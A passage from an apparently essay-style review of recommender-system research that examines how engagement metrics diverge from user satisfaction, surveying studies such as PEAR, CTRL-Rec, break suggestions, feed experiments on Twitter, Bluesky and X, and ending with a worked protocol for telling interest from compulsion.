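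The assumption is easier to miss in *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which trains a recommender on "human preferences". These come from a teacher rather than the user. The teacher, who may be a crowdworker or a simple program, compares two histories of app use and picks the better one, and the system learns a reward function from these choices. The teacher picks the history in which the user visits more often and consumes more per visit, because Xue and colleagues take rising activity as a sign of satisfaction. In the model of wanted and unwanted items, a switch to more moreish content can lengthen sessions while making the user worse off. If the user kept visiting as often, this teacher would count the switch as an improvement.

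*Recommender System as Slow and Fast Thinkers* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a "slow system" to an ordinary recommender, which becomes the "fast system". The fast system predicts the user's next item in one pass. The slow system refines its internal summary of the user's history over up to three further steps, and a selector determines which users get this extra computation. On five datasets from Amazon and Yelp, this raised a standard ranking score by an average of 7.5% with one base model and 6.7% with another. The selector used the slow system for 59% of users with long histories and 25% of the rest.

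That is a sensible way to spend computing power, but both systems are inside the recommender. Both learn to predict the same next item, and nothing in the training rewards the slow path for representing what the user would choose on reflection. If the gossip reader's next click is gossip, a better slow path predicts gossip more confidently. Even the division of labour is loose. On the beauty products data, the fast path alone scored 0.0418 and the slow path alone 0.0431, while sending 40% of users down the slow path at random scored 0.0438. A random mixture of two fixed predictors should land between them, so training the paths together must have changed what they do. (The learned selector scored 0.0453.)

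Masatlioglu and Vu, by contrast, describe two processes in the user that can be identified by observing choices from menus. They also derive five conditions that those choices must satisfy, so data could show that the model is wrong. Researchers dispute whether people have two such systems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recounts an objection by the psychologists Keren and Schul that speed, effort and awareness don't always go together in experiments, so a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic.

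### Should algorithms infer mental states?

Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *The Inversion Problem* that platforms should stop treating the prediction of behaviour as the goal. They imagine a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner has been limiting how many Doritos they eat by buying only small bags. When the bags empty quickly, the pantry orders bigger ones. Its forecasts are already excellent, and improving them won't help, because the owner wanted it to learn something other than what they will eat.

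They compare this to sonar. A submarine commander knows only when echoes return and uses physics to convert those times into distances. Psychology would have to turn clicks into preferences in the same way, but it mostly can't yet, because its theories tend to predict the direction of an effect and not its size. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) also argue that algorithms need to be designed with psychology in mind. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views over-represent fast, emotional reactions.

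Kleinberg and colleagues suggest two ways to start. A platform can compare users' more automatic behaviours with their less automatic ones, as Agan and colleagues also propose. It has the most reason to doubt clicks where the two differ most. It can also survey a small sample of users and extend their answers to similar people and items. If 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and 18-year-old athletes don't, the pantry can apply that rule to owners who weren't surveyed.

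A user's mental state may not be identifiable from behaviour, as Kleinberg and colleagues largely accept. By "preferences" they mean what people would choose if they deliberated more, and they say in a note that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. They also point out that data on more and less automatic behaviour can't show how much bias would remain in behaviour less automatic than any on record, where the bias might level off or fall quickly. But they argue that even an imperfect inversion from behaviour to mental state is useful. It could give a "psychological uncertainty interval" instead of a single answer. An automated pantry that delivered vegetables as before but treated the user's preference for Doritos as uncertain would already be an improvement.

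I find that reply convincing up to a point, and it amounts to the third row of the table. But the interval is only as reliable as the assumed limits on bias. Their main example of success, correcting for position bias in search results, is also unusually easy because a search engine can move a result and observe the effect.

A second objection is paternalism. Kleinberg and colleagues believe that people explore too little, so their past choices understate how much they like variety. To correct for this, they write, a recommender would have to override users and offer them things they appear not to want. Someone who simply enjoys the same five websites might resent that. The strength of the objection depends on what the platform does when it is unsure. In the table, a contented gossip reader is 2 units worse off if the platform puts gossip one tap away and 7 units worse off if it removes gossip.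 Only the first option gives the reader an easy way to show that the platform was wrong.

Privacy is a harder problem because correcting a bias can require data that the platform would otherwise have no reason to hold. The Facebook audit found own-group bias, and Kleinberg and colleagues say the key variable to collect at scale to remove it is the race or religion of the friend who posted. A model of self-control could also be misused. An estimate of which videos a particular person can't resist would help a well-meaning platform ration them, but it would be just as useful to an advertiser or to the platform's next owner.

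### A gap without any irrationality

Engagement and utility can diverge even when users don't act on impulse. In the model of popular and niche items by Besbes and colleagues, every user picks whichever option is best at that moment, including ignoring the feed, but a platform that maximises clicks still serves them badly.

Besbes and colleagues prove that, for any given degree of patience, a platform gets the most clicks by never showing a niche item if the item's fans are rare enough. Suppose, for example, that a popular item is worth 1 to everybody. Shown two popular items, any user clicks one of them 84% of the time. Replacing one with a niche item lowers that rate to 76% for the many users who don't care for niche content. For the rare fan, it raises the rate to nearly 100% at most, however much the fan loves the item. If one user in 1,000 is a fan, the platform needs more than 600 visits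 per user to win back the clicks it lost by looking for fans.

Their alternative, PEAR, starts everyone with one popular and one niche item. After each visit it updates the probability that the user is a fan, and it switches to two popular items once that probability drops below its starting value. When fans are very rare and very keen, a fan almost always clicks the niche item, so PEAR stops showing it after the first visit without such a click. Other users click it by chance 9% of the time, so they see it for about 1.1 visits on average.

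The table compares PEAR with showing only popular items, as fans become very rare. The discount factor is the weight the platform gives to each visit relative to the one before:

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The recommender loses clicks only at the start, while fans of the niche item benefit on every later visit. Showing two items at once also reduces the number of lost clicks, since a user who dislikes the niche item can click the other one.

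The gain of over 50% depends on how the model sets utilities. It assumes that niche items have zero average utility across all users, so the fewer fans there are, the more each must value them. If one user in 100 is a fan, a niche item is worth 99 to that person. If it were worth only 3, the utility lost in one exploratory visit would take about two dozen later visits to recover, even if that visit identified every fan. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a simpler policy that doesn't require knowing any utilities in advance. It shows a mixture of item types for a fixed number of visits, then whichever type the user clicked more. With a patient platform, this policy also greatly increased utility while losing few clicks when most users had little taste for niche items.

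Exploration can make up for a shortage of data, but it doesn't correct bias in the data. PEAR treats a click on the niche item as evidence that the user is a fan. If the item is a lurid video that people click on impulse and regret, PEAR will keep showing it to the people who can't resist it. Besbes and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences to future work.

### Letting users say what they want

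Some questions are cheaper to ask than to infer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type requests such as "Never recommend me war movies", and add a term for the request to the usual weighted score:

$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \sum_k w_k f_k(u,i) + w\,v(u,i,r).$$

The sum is the ordinary forecast of what user $u$ will do with item $i$, and $v$ estimates how well the item suits the request $r$. A language model could judge this for a single item, but not for millions of items each time a user types a request. The researchers had a language model make 220,000 such judgements about films in advance, and trained two smaller models to imitate them. One model turns the user and the request into a list of numbers, the other turns each film into a list, and the inner product of the two lists approximates $v$. The platform computes the film lists beforehand, so each request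 requires only one new list.

The first experiment tested how far requests can move a feed. A language model tried to make one MovieLens member's recommendations resemble another's by writing a request and revising it up to three times. The requests closed roughly 30% to 45% of the gap that remained after filtering by genre and decade.

Then 19 users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes with the filters alone and eight minutes with filters and requests together, in varying order. They rated each version on seven-point scales:

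| Measure | With requests | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Effort | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Recommended films already watched | 5% | 15% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% |

The differences in effort and interest were not statistically significant, though with 19 people a real change could easily have gone unnoticed. The participants were film enthusiasts, some recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and they knew which version had the new feature. People may also mark a film "Interested" and never watch it, just as Quickflix customers left highbrow DVDs unwatched.

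A request can work as a commitment. Someone who asks in the afternoon for no political posts after eight is telling the platform to put their afternoon preference ahead of their evening one, at least as they judge it that afternoon. But someone still has to set the weight $w$ given to the request. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms usually set weights through experiments, and suggest that users might set this one themselves. If a platform tunes $w$ to maximise engagement, it will count the user's request only to the extent that granting it keeps them on the app.

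### Steering by refusal

Users can train a feed without typing requests by turning items down. In Shirali's model, this benefits only users who look far enough ahead, and they must look further ahead when the two items are closer in value. The threshold is five steps when the items' rewards are 10 and 8, and 20 steps when they are 10 and 9.5.

A patient user gives up a fixed amount by refusing tempting items until the algorithm learns their preference, and gets the better items from then on. An impatient user takes the tempting item each time and loses 2 units at every step for as long as the feed lasts. If enough users prefer the better item, the algorithm offers it first, and those users lose nothing by being willing to refuse the tempting one. The loss therefore falls on people whose tastes differ from those of most users.

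A button for signalling disinterest lowers the threshold, but the formula has an awkward implication. Let $h_a$ and $h_b$ be how long the tempting and the better item hold the user, $r_a$ and $r_b$ their rewards, and $c$ the cost of pressing the button. The required horizon shrinks by the fraction

$$\frac{r_a}{r_b}\cdot\frac{h_b}{h_a} - \frac{c}{r_b}.$$

The button helps least when the temptation is strongest. The earlier reduction from five steps to 3.5 was for a tempting item that holds people twice as long as the better one. If it holds them ten times as long, even a free button only reduces the five steps to 4.6, and one that costs 1 doesn't help. The button lets users sometimes watch the tempting item while they signal, but the longer each viewing lasts, the less often they can watch before the algorithm rates that item as more engaging anyway. Shirali also assumes that users know what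 each item is worth to them and that the algorithm fully accounts for their strategy, which overestimates both.

### Suggesting a break

If the platform suspects that the best option is to close the app, it can say so. Many apps offer break reminders, which users have to set up themselves. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, ask when a platform should suggest breaks unprompted. They borrow equations from ecology, where predators that eat too much prey end up starving. Here the user's rate of requests $\lambda$ feeds on interest $z$, which use depletes and rest restores. If the platform answers a share $p$ of requests with a suggestion to take a break,

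$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = -\alpha\lambda + \beta z\lambda(1-p), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \gamma z(1-z) - \delta z\lambda(1-p),$$

where $\alpha$ is how fast the habit fades, $\beta$ how strongly good recommendations reinforce it, $\gamma$ how fast interest recovers and $\delta$ how fast use wears it down. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the long-run level of use,

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\gamma}{\delta}\cdot\frac{1}{1-p}\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\beta(1-p)}\right),$$

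which is highest at $p = 1 - 2\alpha/\beta$, or at zero if that is negative. Users whom the recommendations pull in strongly should get many breaks, and others none.

With $\alpha/\beta = 0.3$, the best share of breaks is 40%, and requests rise by 19% compared with no breaks. But $\lambda$ includes requests that the platform answers with a break. The rate at which the user receives items, $(1-p)\lambda^*$, falls by 29%. Whether the policy is good for the platform therefore depends on whether it counts requests or items received.

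In simulations based on MovieLens ratings, a policy that learned when to suggest breaks raised long-term engagement by 5.98%. A fixed rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a threshold raised it by 5.74%, although the researchers chose that threshold with hindsight. The simulations did not test whether real people would stop when prompted. Saig and Rosenfeld assume that long-term engagement is closely tied to well-being, and their policy suggests a break only when it predicts that the user will return and use the system more. It could therefore suggest no breaks to hooked users, since a break might only reduce their scrolling.

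### What platforms already do

Large platforms look beyond engagement when they rank content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms and several research institutions. Most platforms give substantial weight to quality scores, which rate an item the same way for every user, for instance as clickbait or as informative. They do so partly because high engagement often doesn't mean high quality. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

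Ranking for quality can reduce engagement at first and increase it later. Facebook removed most quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. These results give platforms a business reason to distrust clicks. They are weaker evidence about what users prefer, because they still measure use of the product.

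Five of the seven platforms also surveyed users about single items and used models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform put the typical correlation between prediction and answer at around 0.2, so the model explains about 4% of the variation. Some platforms said that such predictions are associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can get quite different answers, so a platform that tries several questions can pick whichever one justifies what it already wanted to do.

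At most a few per cent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. Their input can still be informative. When Facebook used a small "X" on each post to predict what people would dislike, the share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3%. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2025 update of the workshop report for the same low usage, and Mozilla research that found such controls often ineffective.

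When few people change a setting, that doesn't show the rest are content with it. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document, made public in a court case, about the option to hide the number of likes. When people had to switch the option on, 0.72% hid the counts. When it was on from the start, 35% left them hidden. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 34% of people keep whichever setting they are given. Their behaviour can't show which one they prefer, so the platform has to choose their default without knowing.

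## How can an evaluation tell satisfaction from compulsion?

A platform that changes a default setting or a whole feed needs a way to check whether its users are better off. Most tests measure either how well a model predicts behaviour or how much a change affects it. Both kinds can give the same result for a satisfied user as for a compulsive one, who keeps scrolling when they would rather stop.

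### A tie between two good forecasters

Researchers usually begin by testing a user model offline. They hide part of the log, fit the model to the rest, and score its predictions of the hidden clicks. Take two of the explanations that fit the reader who clicks gossip over the report 80% of the time: model A, in which the reader prefers gossip but is sometimes inattentive, and model B, in which the reader prefers the report but often clicks gossip on impulse. If the hidden part of the log contains $n$ pairings and $k$ clicks on gossip, both models give that log the probability

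$$0.8^{k} \times 0.2^{\,n-k}.$$

The two models tie for every $k$ and $n$, so no log of this kind is evidence for one over the other. But a recommender built on model A ranks gossip first, while one built on model B ranks the report first. The same problem arises for any two observationally equivalent models and any score that depends only on the forecasts and the clicks.

If the models are not exactly equivalent, one will predict behaviour better, but it may not be the one that is right about preferences. In Shah and colleagues' maze experiments, the method that predicted behaviour best inferred rewards that were almost useless.

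Some offline tests appear to measure preferences directly, but they infer them from past choices. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a feed is more mainstream than its user's taste. It acknowledges that the user's true preference is unknown, so it estimates that preference from past interactions. This can reveal that a recommender is pushing hits on someone who mostly plays obscure music. But if a listener plays hits only because they are always at the top of the screen, and would rather hear something else, a feed full of hits still gets an excellent score because it matches the listener's history.

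### What an A/B test identifies

In an A/B test, a platform randomly assigns users to an old or a new version of the feed. Let $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ be the outcomes a user would have with each. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0)\,],$$

the average causal effect of the new version on whatever $Y$ measures. Randomisation rules out many other explanations, such as a change of season or a difference in who chose the new version. It can't show that more of $Y$ is good for the user.

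The model of wanted and unwanted items gives a clear example. Suppose each wanted item is worth 3 and each item takes time worth 1. A platform tests two redesigns:

| | Old feed | Redesign that holds interest | Redesign that feeds impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreishness $p$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Span $q$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average items per session | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Utility per visit | 3 | 9 | 0 |

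Both redesigns double session length, but one triples the user's utility and the other reduces it to zero. Swapping $p$ and $q$ doesn't change the distribution of session lengths, so tests of the two redesigns would also show the same median and the same share of very long sessions.

An A/B test may also measure more than the effect of the change being tested. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a "sleep reminder" campaign that a short-video platform ran to reduce late-night use. The campaign raised late-night engagement by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. In the researchers' explanation, the campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted, and the recommender learned from the response. The measured effect therefore includes a change in the recommender as well as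 people's reaction to the reminder. To measure the effect of the reminder alone, a platform would have to stop the recommender from learning from it.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

An evaluation can look for a gap between engagement and satisfaction by asking people about the items an engagement-based feed selects for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this for Twitter, now X, in February 2023. Their 806 participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

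Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets from each participant's engagement-based timeline while hiding them from view. At the same time, they retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. This reverse-chronological timeline depends on whom the participant follows, not on the algorithm's ranking. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. People could take part once in each of four waves, and the study collected 1,730 responses in total.

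The table shows how the engagement-based timeline differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation of each measure in the chronological timeline.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed | +0.22 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 |
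| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

All these differences are statistically significant. The increase in anger was larger among political tweets, at 0.75 for anger expressed and 0.37 for anger felt. The researchers had predicted that the algorithm's choices would leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep users coming back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, more anxious and sadder.

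Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the engagement-based timeline makes people spend more time on the site than the chronological one. Yet participants said they wanted the tweets in the engagement-based timeline only very slightly more than those in the chronological one, and they wanted its political tweets less. Time spent would have been a poor guide to what these users said they wanted.

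Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each participant. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one, and it made readers happier. It also contained more tweets people wanted, but this is not a finding, because the researchers used those same answers to choose the tweets. A platform would have to predict the answers before it could build such a timeline.

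As a side effect, the new timeline showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, which was almost the only reason it was less partisan. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the engagement-ranked timeline did, but about as much towards the other. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two timelines. In the Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues, by contrast, ranking by stated preference reduced the advantage of the user's own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's favouring of their own political side may be partly a deliberate preference.

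A small change to the method avoided most of the problem. With only three possible answers, many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead ranked the less hostile of the tied tweets higher, the timeline contained far fewer hostile tweets without showing more from the reader's own side. Their pool of tweets was very small, though, and engagement ranking had selected about half of it. A platform could search millions of posts, rather than a small pool, for civil ones from the other side.

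The conclusion that engagement ranking serves users badly depends on the normative assumption that what people say they want to be shown reflects their real preferences better than what holds their attention. That is plausible for an angry tweet that someone reads and then asks not to see again. But a user may also say no to a distressing report that they are glad to have read, or to a spiteful joke that they enjoy but think they shouldn't. Even without the assumption, the audit gives good evidence that ranking by engagement and ranking by stated preference favour different political tweets.

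The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and answering questions about some twenty tweets may have tired them. They also judged each tweet separately, so their answers can't show how they would feel after using a different feed for weeks.

### Using a different feed for weeks

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Neither result shows which feed users were happier with.

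Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how much people enjoyed the social network Bluesky as well as how they used it. Researchers led by William Brady randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and a "diversified" one reduced the influence of the most extreme users. After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed. But the amount people posted, liked or shared did not differ significantly between the engagement-based feed and the other two, so those actions would not have revealed the difference in enjoyment.

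People may rarely react to posts that bother them. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that users of the engagement-based feed saw 57.3% more political posts after the election than users of the chronological feed. But hardly anyone in the study interacted with toxic posts or with the moral and emotional posts that the algorithm amplified. It is therefore hard to tell from likes and shares how most people felt about seeing these posts.

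The largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), recorded both how long people used each platform and what their experiences there were like. It used a browser extension to give 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X either the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives over six months. The alternatives promoted material such as constructive posts, reliable news or views that challenge political stereotypes.

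Averaged over the five alternatives, active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. An index of users' experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations, and well-being did not change detectably. The index combines answers to four questions about whether, in the previous two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The decline in the index came mainly from the alternative that added news (−0.068) and the one that challenged stereotypes (−0.064).

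The index combines all three platforms, so it doesn't show that people spent longer on X while enjoying it less. It also combines different standards of what is good. Someone who reads more news may see more that seems bad for the world and still be glad to know about it. Stray and colleagues suggest that the news itself was unpleasant, or that the new posts replaced ones users valued. Their alternative algorithms also slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, so a platform might accept a small loss of satisfaction for that benefit.

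Only 3,739 of the participants completed the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups, so the comparison is more likely to be fair. But people who disliked the changes and people who disliked the original feed could have left in equal numbers, and the remaining participants' answers would not show either complaint.

Removing content that people say they don't want doesn't necessarily reduce engagement. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested this on X, in an experiment that Scientific American describes as lasting ten days, with more than 1,200 volunteers. Those who saw fewer polarising posts felt warmer towards their political opponents, and the paper reports no significant change in the usual measures of engagement. But feeling warmer towards opponents doesn't show that people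 were more satisfied with the feed, and ten days is too short to show whether they would eventually have left.

### Simulated users with known preferences

Real users' preferences are unknown, but researchers who write a simulation decide what its users want. They can therefore check whether a recommender serves those simulated users, but they have already decided which behaviour counts as satisfaction and which as compulsion.

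*ANCHOR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to imitate unwanted clicks. The model reads a user's past clicks and writes a profile of their preferences. It then receives a list of new items and instructions to click some for one of five reasons: by accident, out of curiosity, because of a catchy title, because the item is popular, or because it is near the top. *ANCHOR* calls all five "noise", but the last three are biases because each systematically favours certain items.

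They train a second model to distinguish these invented clicks from the user's recorded ones, and use it to remove suspicious clicks from the real log. On the MovieLens data, one standard recommender placed 15.6% of users' hidden items in its top ten before the cleaning and 20.2% after it. With randomly chosen items in place of the language model's clicks, the figure was 14.4%, so the invented clicks contained useful information.

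However, they were useful for predicting recorded interactions, some of which may have been impulsive. If the gossip reader's history is mostly gossip, the profile will list gossip as an interest. An occasional click on a long report may look like noise, even if it is one of the few clicks the reader is glad of. The instructions for curiosity clicks specify items unlike the user's "core habits", so the method is also trained to remove the first sign of a new interest. To test whether the method finds unwanted clicks, the researchers would need to ask people which of their real clicks they regret.

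In Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, the simulated users have a habitual and a forward-looking part, much like system 1 and system 2. The value a user gives to action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \beta\,Q_{\text{plan}}(s,a) + (1-\beta)\,Q_{\text{habit}}(s,a),$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of planning. The recommender also has two parts. One earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user refuses. The other earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use.

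The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. In the population with highly addictive content, a recommender that only maximised engagement left most users in an "addicted" pattern. Adding the part that discourages long use made this pattern less common, but many users eventually left. When both parts learned from every interaction, far more users settled into a balanced pattern.

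In this simulation, short use has a 50% chance of turning into prolonged use, and prolonged use can have harmful after-effects. The researchers can recognise addiction because they set the rewards and know which behaviour is best in the long run. The result is evidence that their recommender can reduce overuse when long sessions are harmful, but it can't show whether a particular person's long sessions are harmful.

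The same idea can be tested on two groups of users with identical logs. If a recommender ends every session after three items, utility rises from 0 to 2.58 for users of the redesign that feeds impulse and falls from 9 to 4.65 for users of the redesign that holds interest. The average session is 2.67 items in both groups, so the logs still don't show which group a user belongs to. A simulation needs both groups to show that the limit's value depends on which kind of users the platform has, which the platform doesn't know. With only the first group, the limit would look like a clear success.

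### A worked protocol

Suppose a video app's new feed doubles the average session from three videos to six, and the company is deciding whether to keep it. It should first write down what "better for the user" means. Here, it means the value of the videos that system 2 wants to watch, minus the value of the time spent on all videos. Choosing this measure in advance prevents the company from trying several and reporting the most flattering one.

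Next, the company should list explanations that fit the data. The new feed may hold people's interest for longer, as in the first redesign, or it may be more moreish, as in the second. People may also just be exploring something new, which the company can check by running the test for longer. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking.

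To separate interest from impulse, the company needs an observation on which the two explanations differ. It could add a short pause after each video for a random half of the users of each feed, and ask whether they want to continue. It should keep the recommender from learning from these pauses, or the feed may change as it did after the sleep reminders. If the pause returns control to system 2, only the wanted part of each session remains:

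| | Old feed | New feed, if it holds interest | New feed, if it feeds impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average session without pauses | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| With pauses that only remove impulse | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| With pauses that also put off a quarter of interested users | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The old feed helps to check the pause itself. Its moreishness and span are both 0.5, so swapping them makes no difference, and the model predicts an average of two videos with pauses. If the company observes 1.6, the pause must also be driving away people who want to continue. Let $d$ be the chance that it does so after each wanted video. The average session is then

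$$\frac{1}{1 - q(1-d)},$$

and with $q = 0.5$, an average of 1.6 means that $d = 0.25$. This changes how the company should read the result for the new feed. An average of 2.5 looks close to the 2 that impulse would produce with an ideal pause. But once the company allows for people whom the pause puts off, 2.5 is exactly what the interest explanation predicts. The impulse explanation can't produce it at all, because $q = 0.5$ never gives an average above 2.

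Suppose instead that the new feed also averages 1.6 videos with pauses. Impulse explains this easily. Interest can explain it too, but only if the pause puts off about 53% of interested users on the new feed, compared with 25% on the old one. That might happen if the new feed flows so smoothly that any interruption is more annoying. Unless the company can rule this out, it should report the results under both explanations. It should also show how they change if the videos that only system 1 wants are worth something. The table gives the change in utility per visit from adopting the new feed:

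| Explanation | Only wanted videos count | Each unwanted video is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The new feed holds interest | +6 | +6 |
| The new feed feeds impulse | −3 | 0 |

The new feed is better by both standards if interest explains the longer sessions, and by neither if impulse does. The company can therefore make progress by finding out more about why sessions got longer, without first deciding how much system 1's enjoyment should count.

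An evaluation can compare how long people stay with how long they meant to stay. The company should ask another random group how long they mean to stay before they start watching, so that they can't adjust their answers to fit what they watched. *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a planned lab experiment that also asks questions first. The researchers will ask participants what content they prefer, randomly assign them to simulated feeds, compare what they watch with what they said they preferred, and measure how the feeds affect their well-being.
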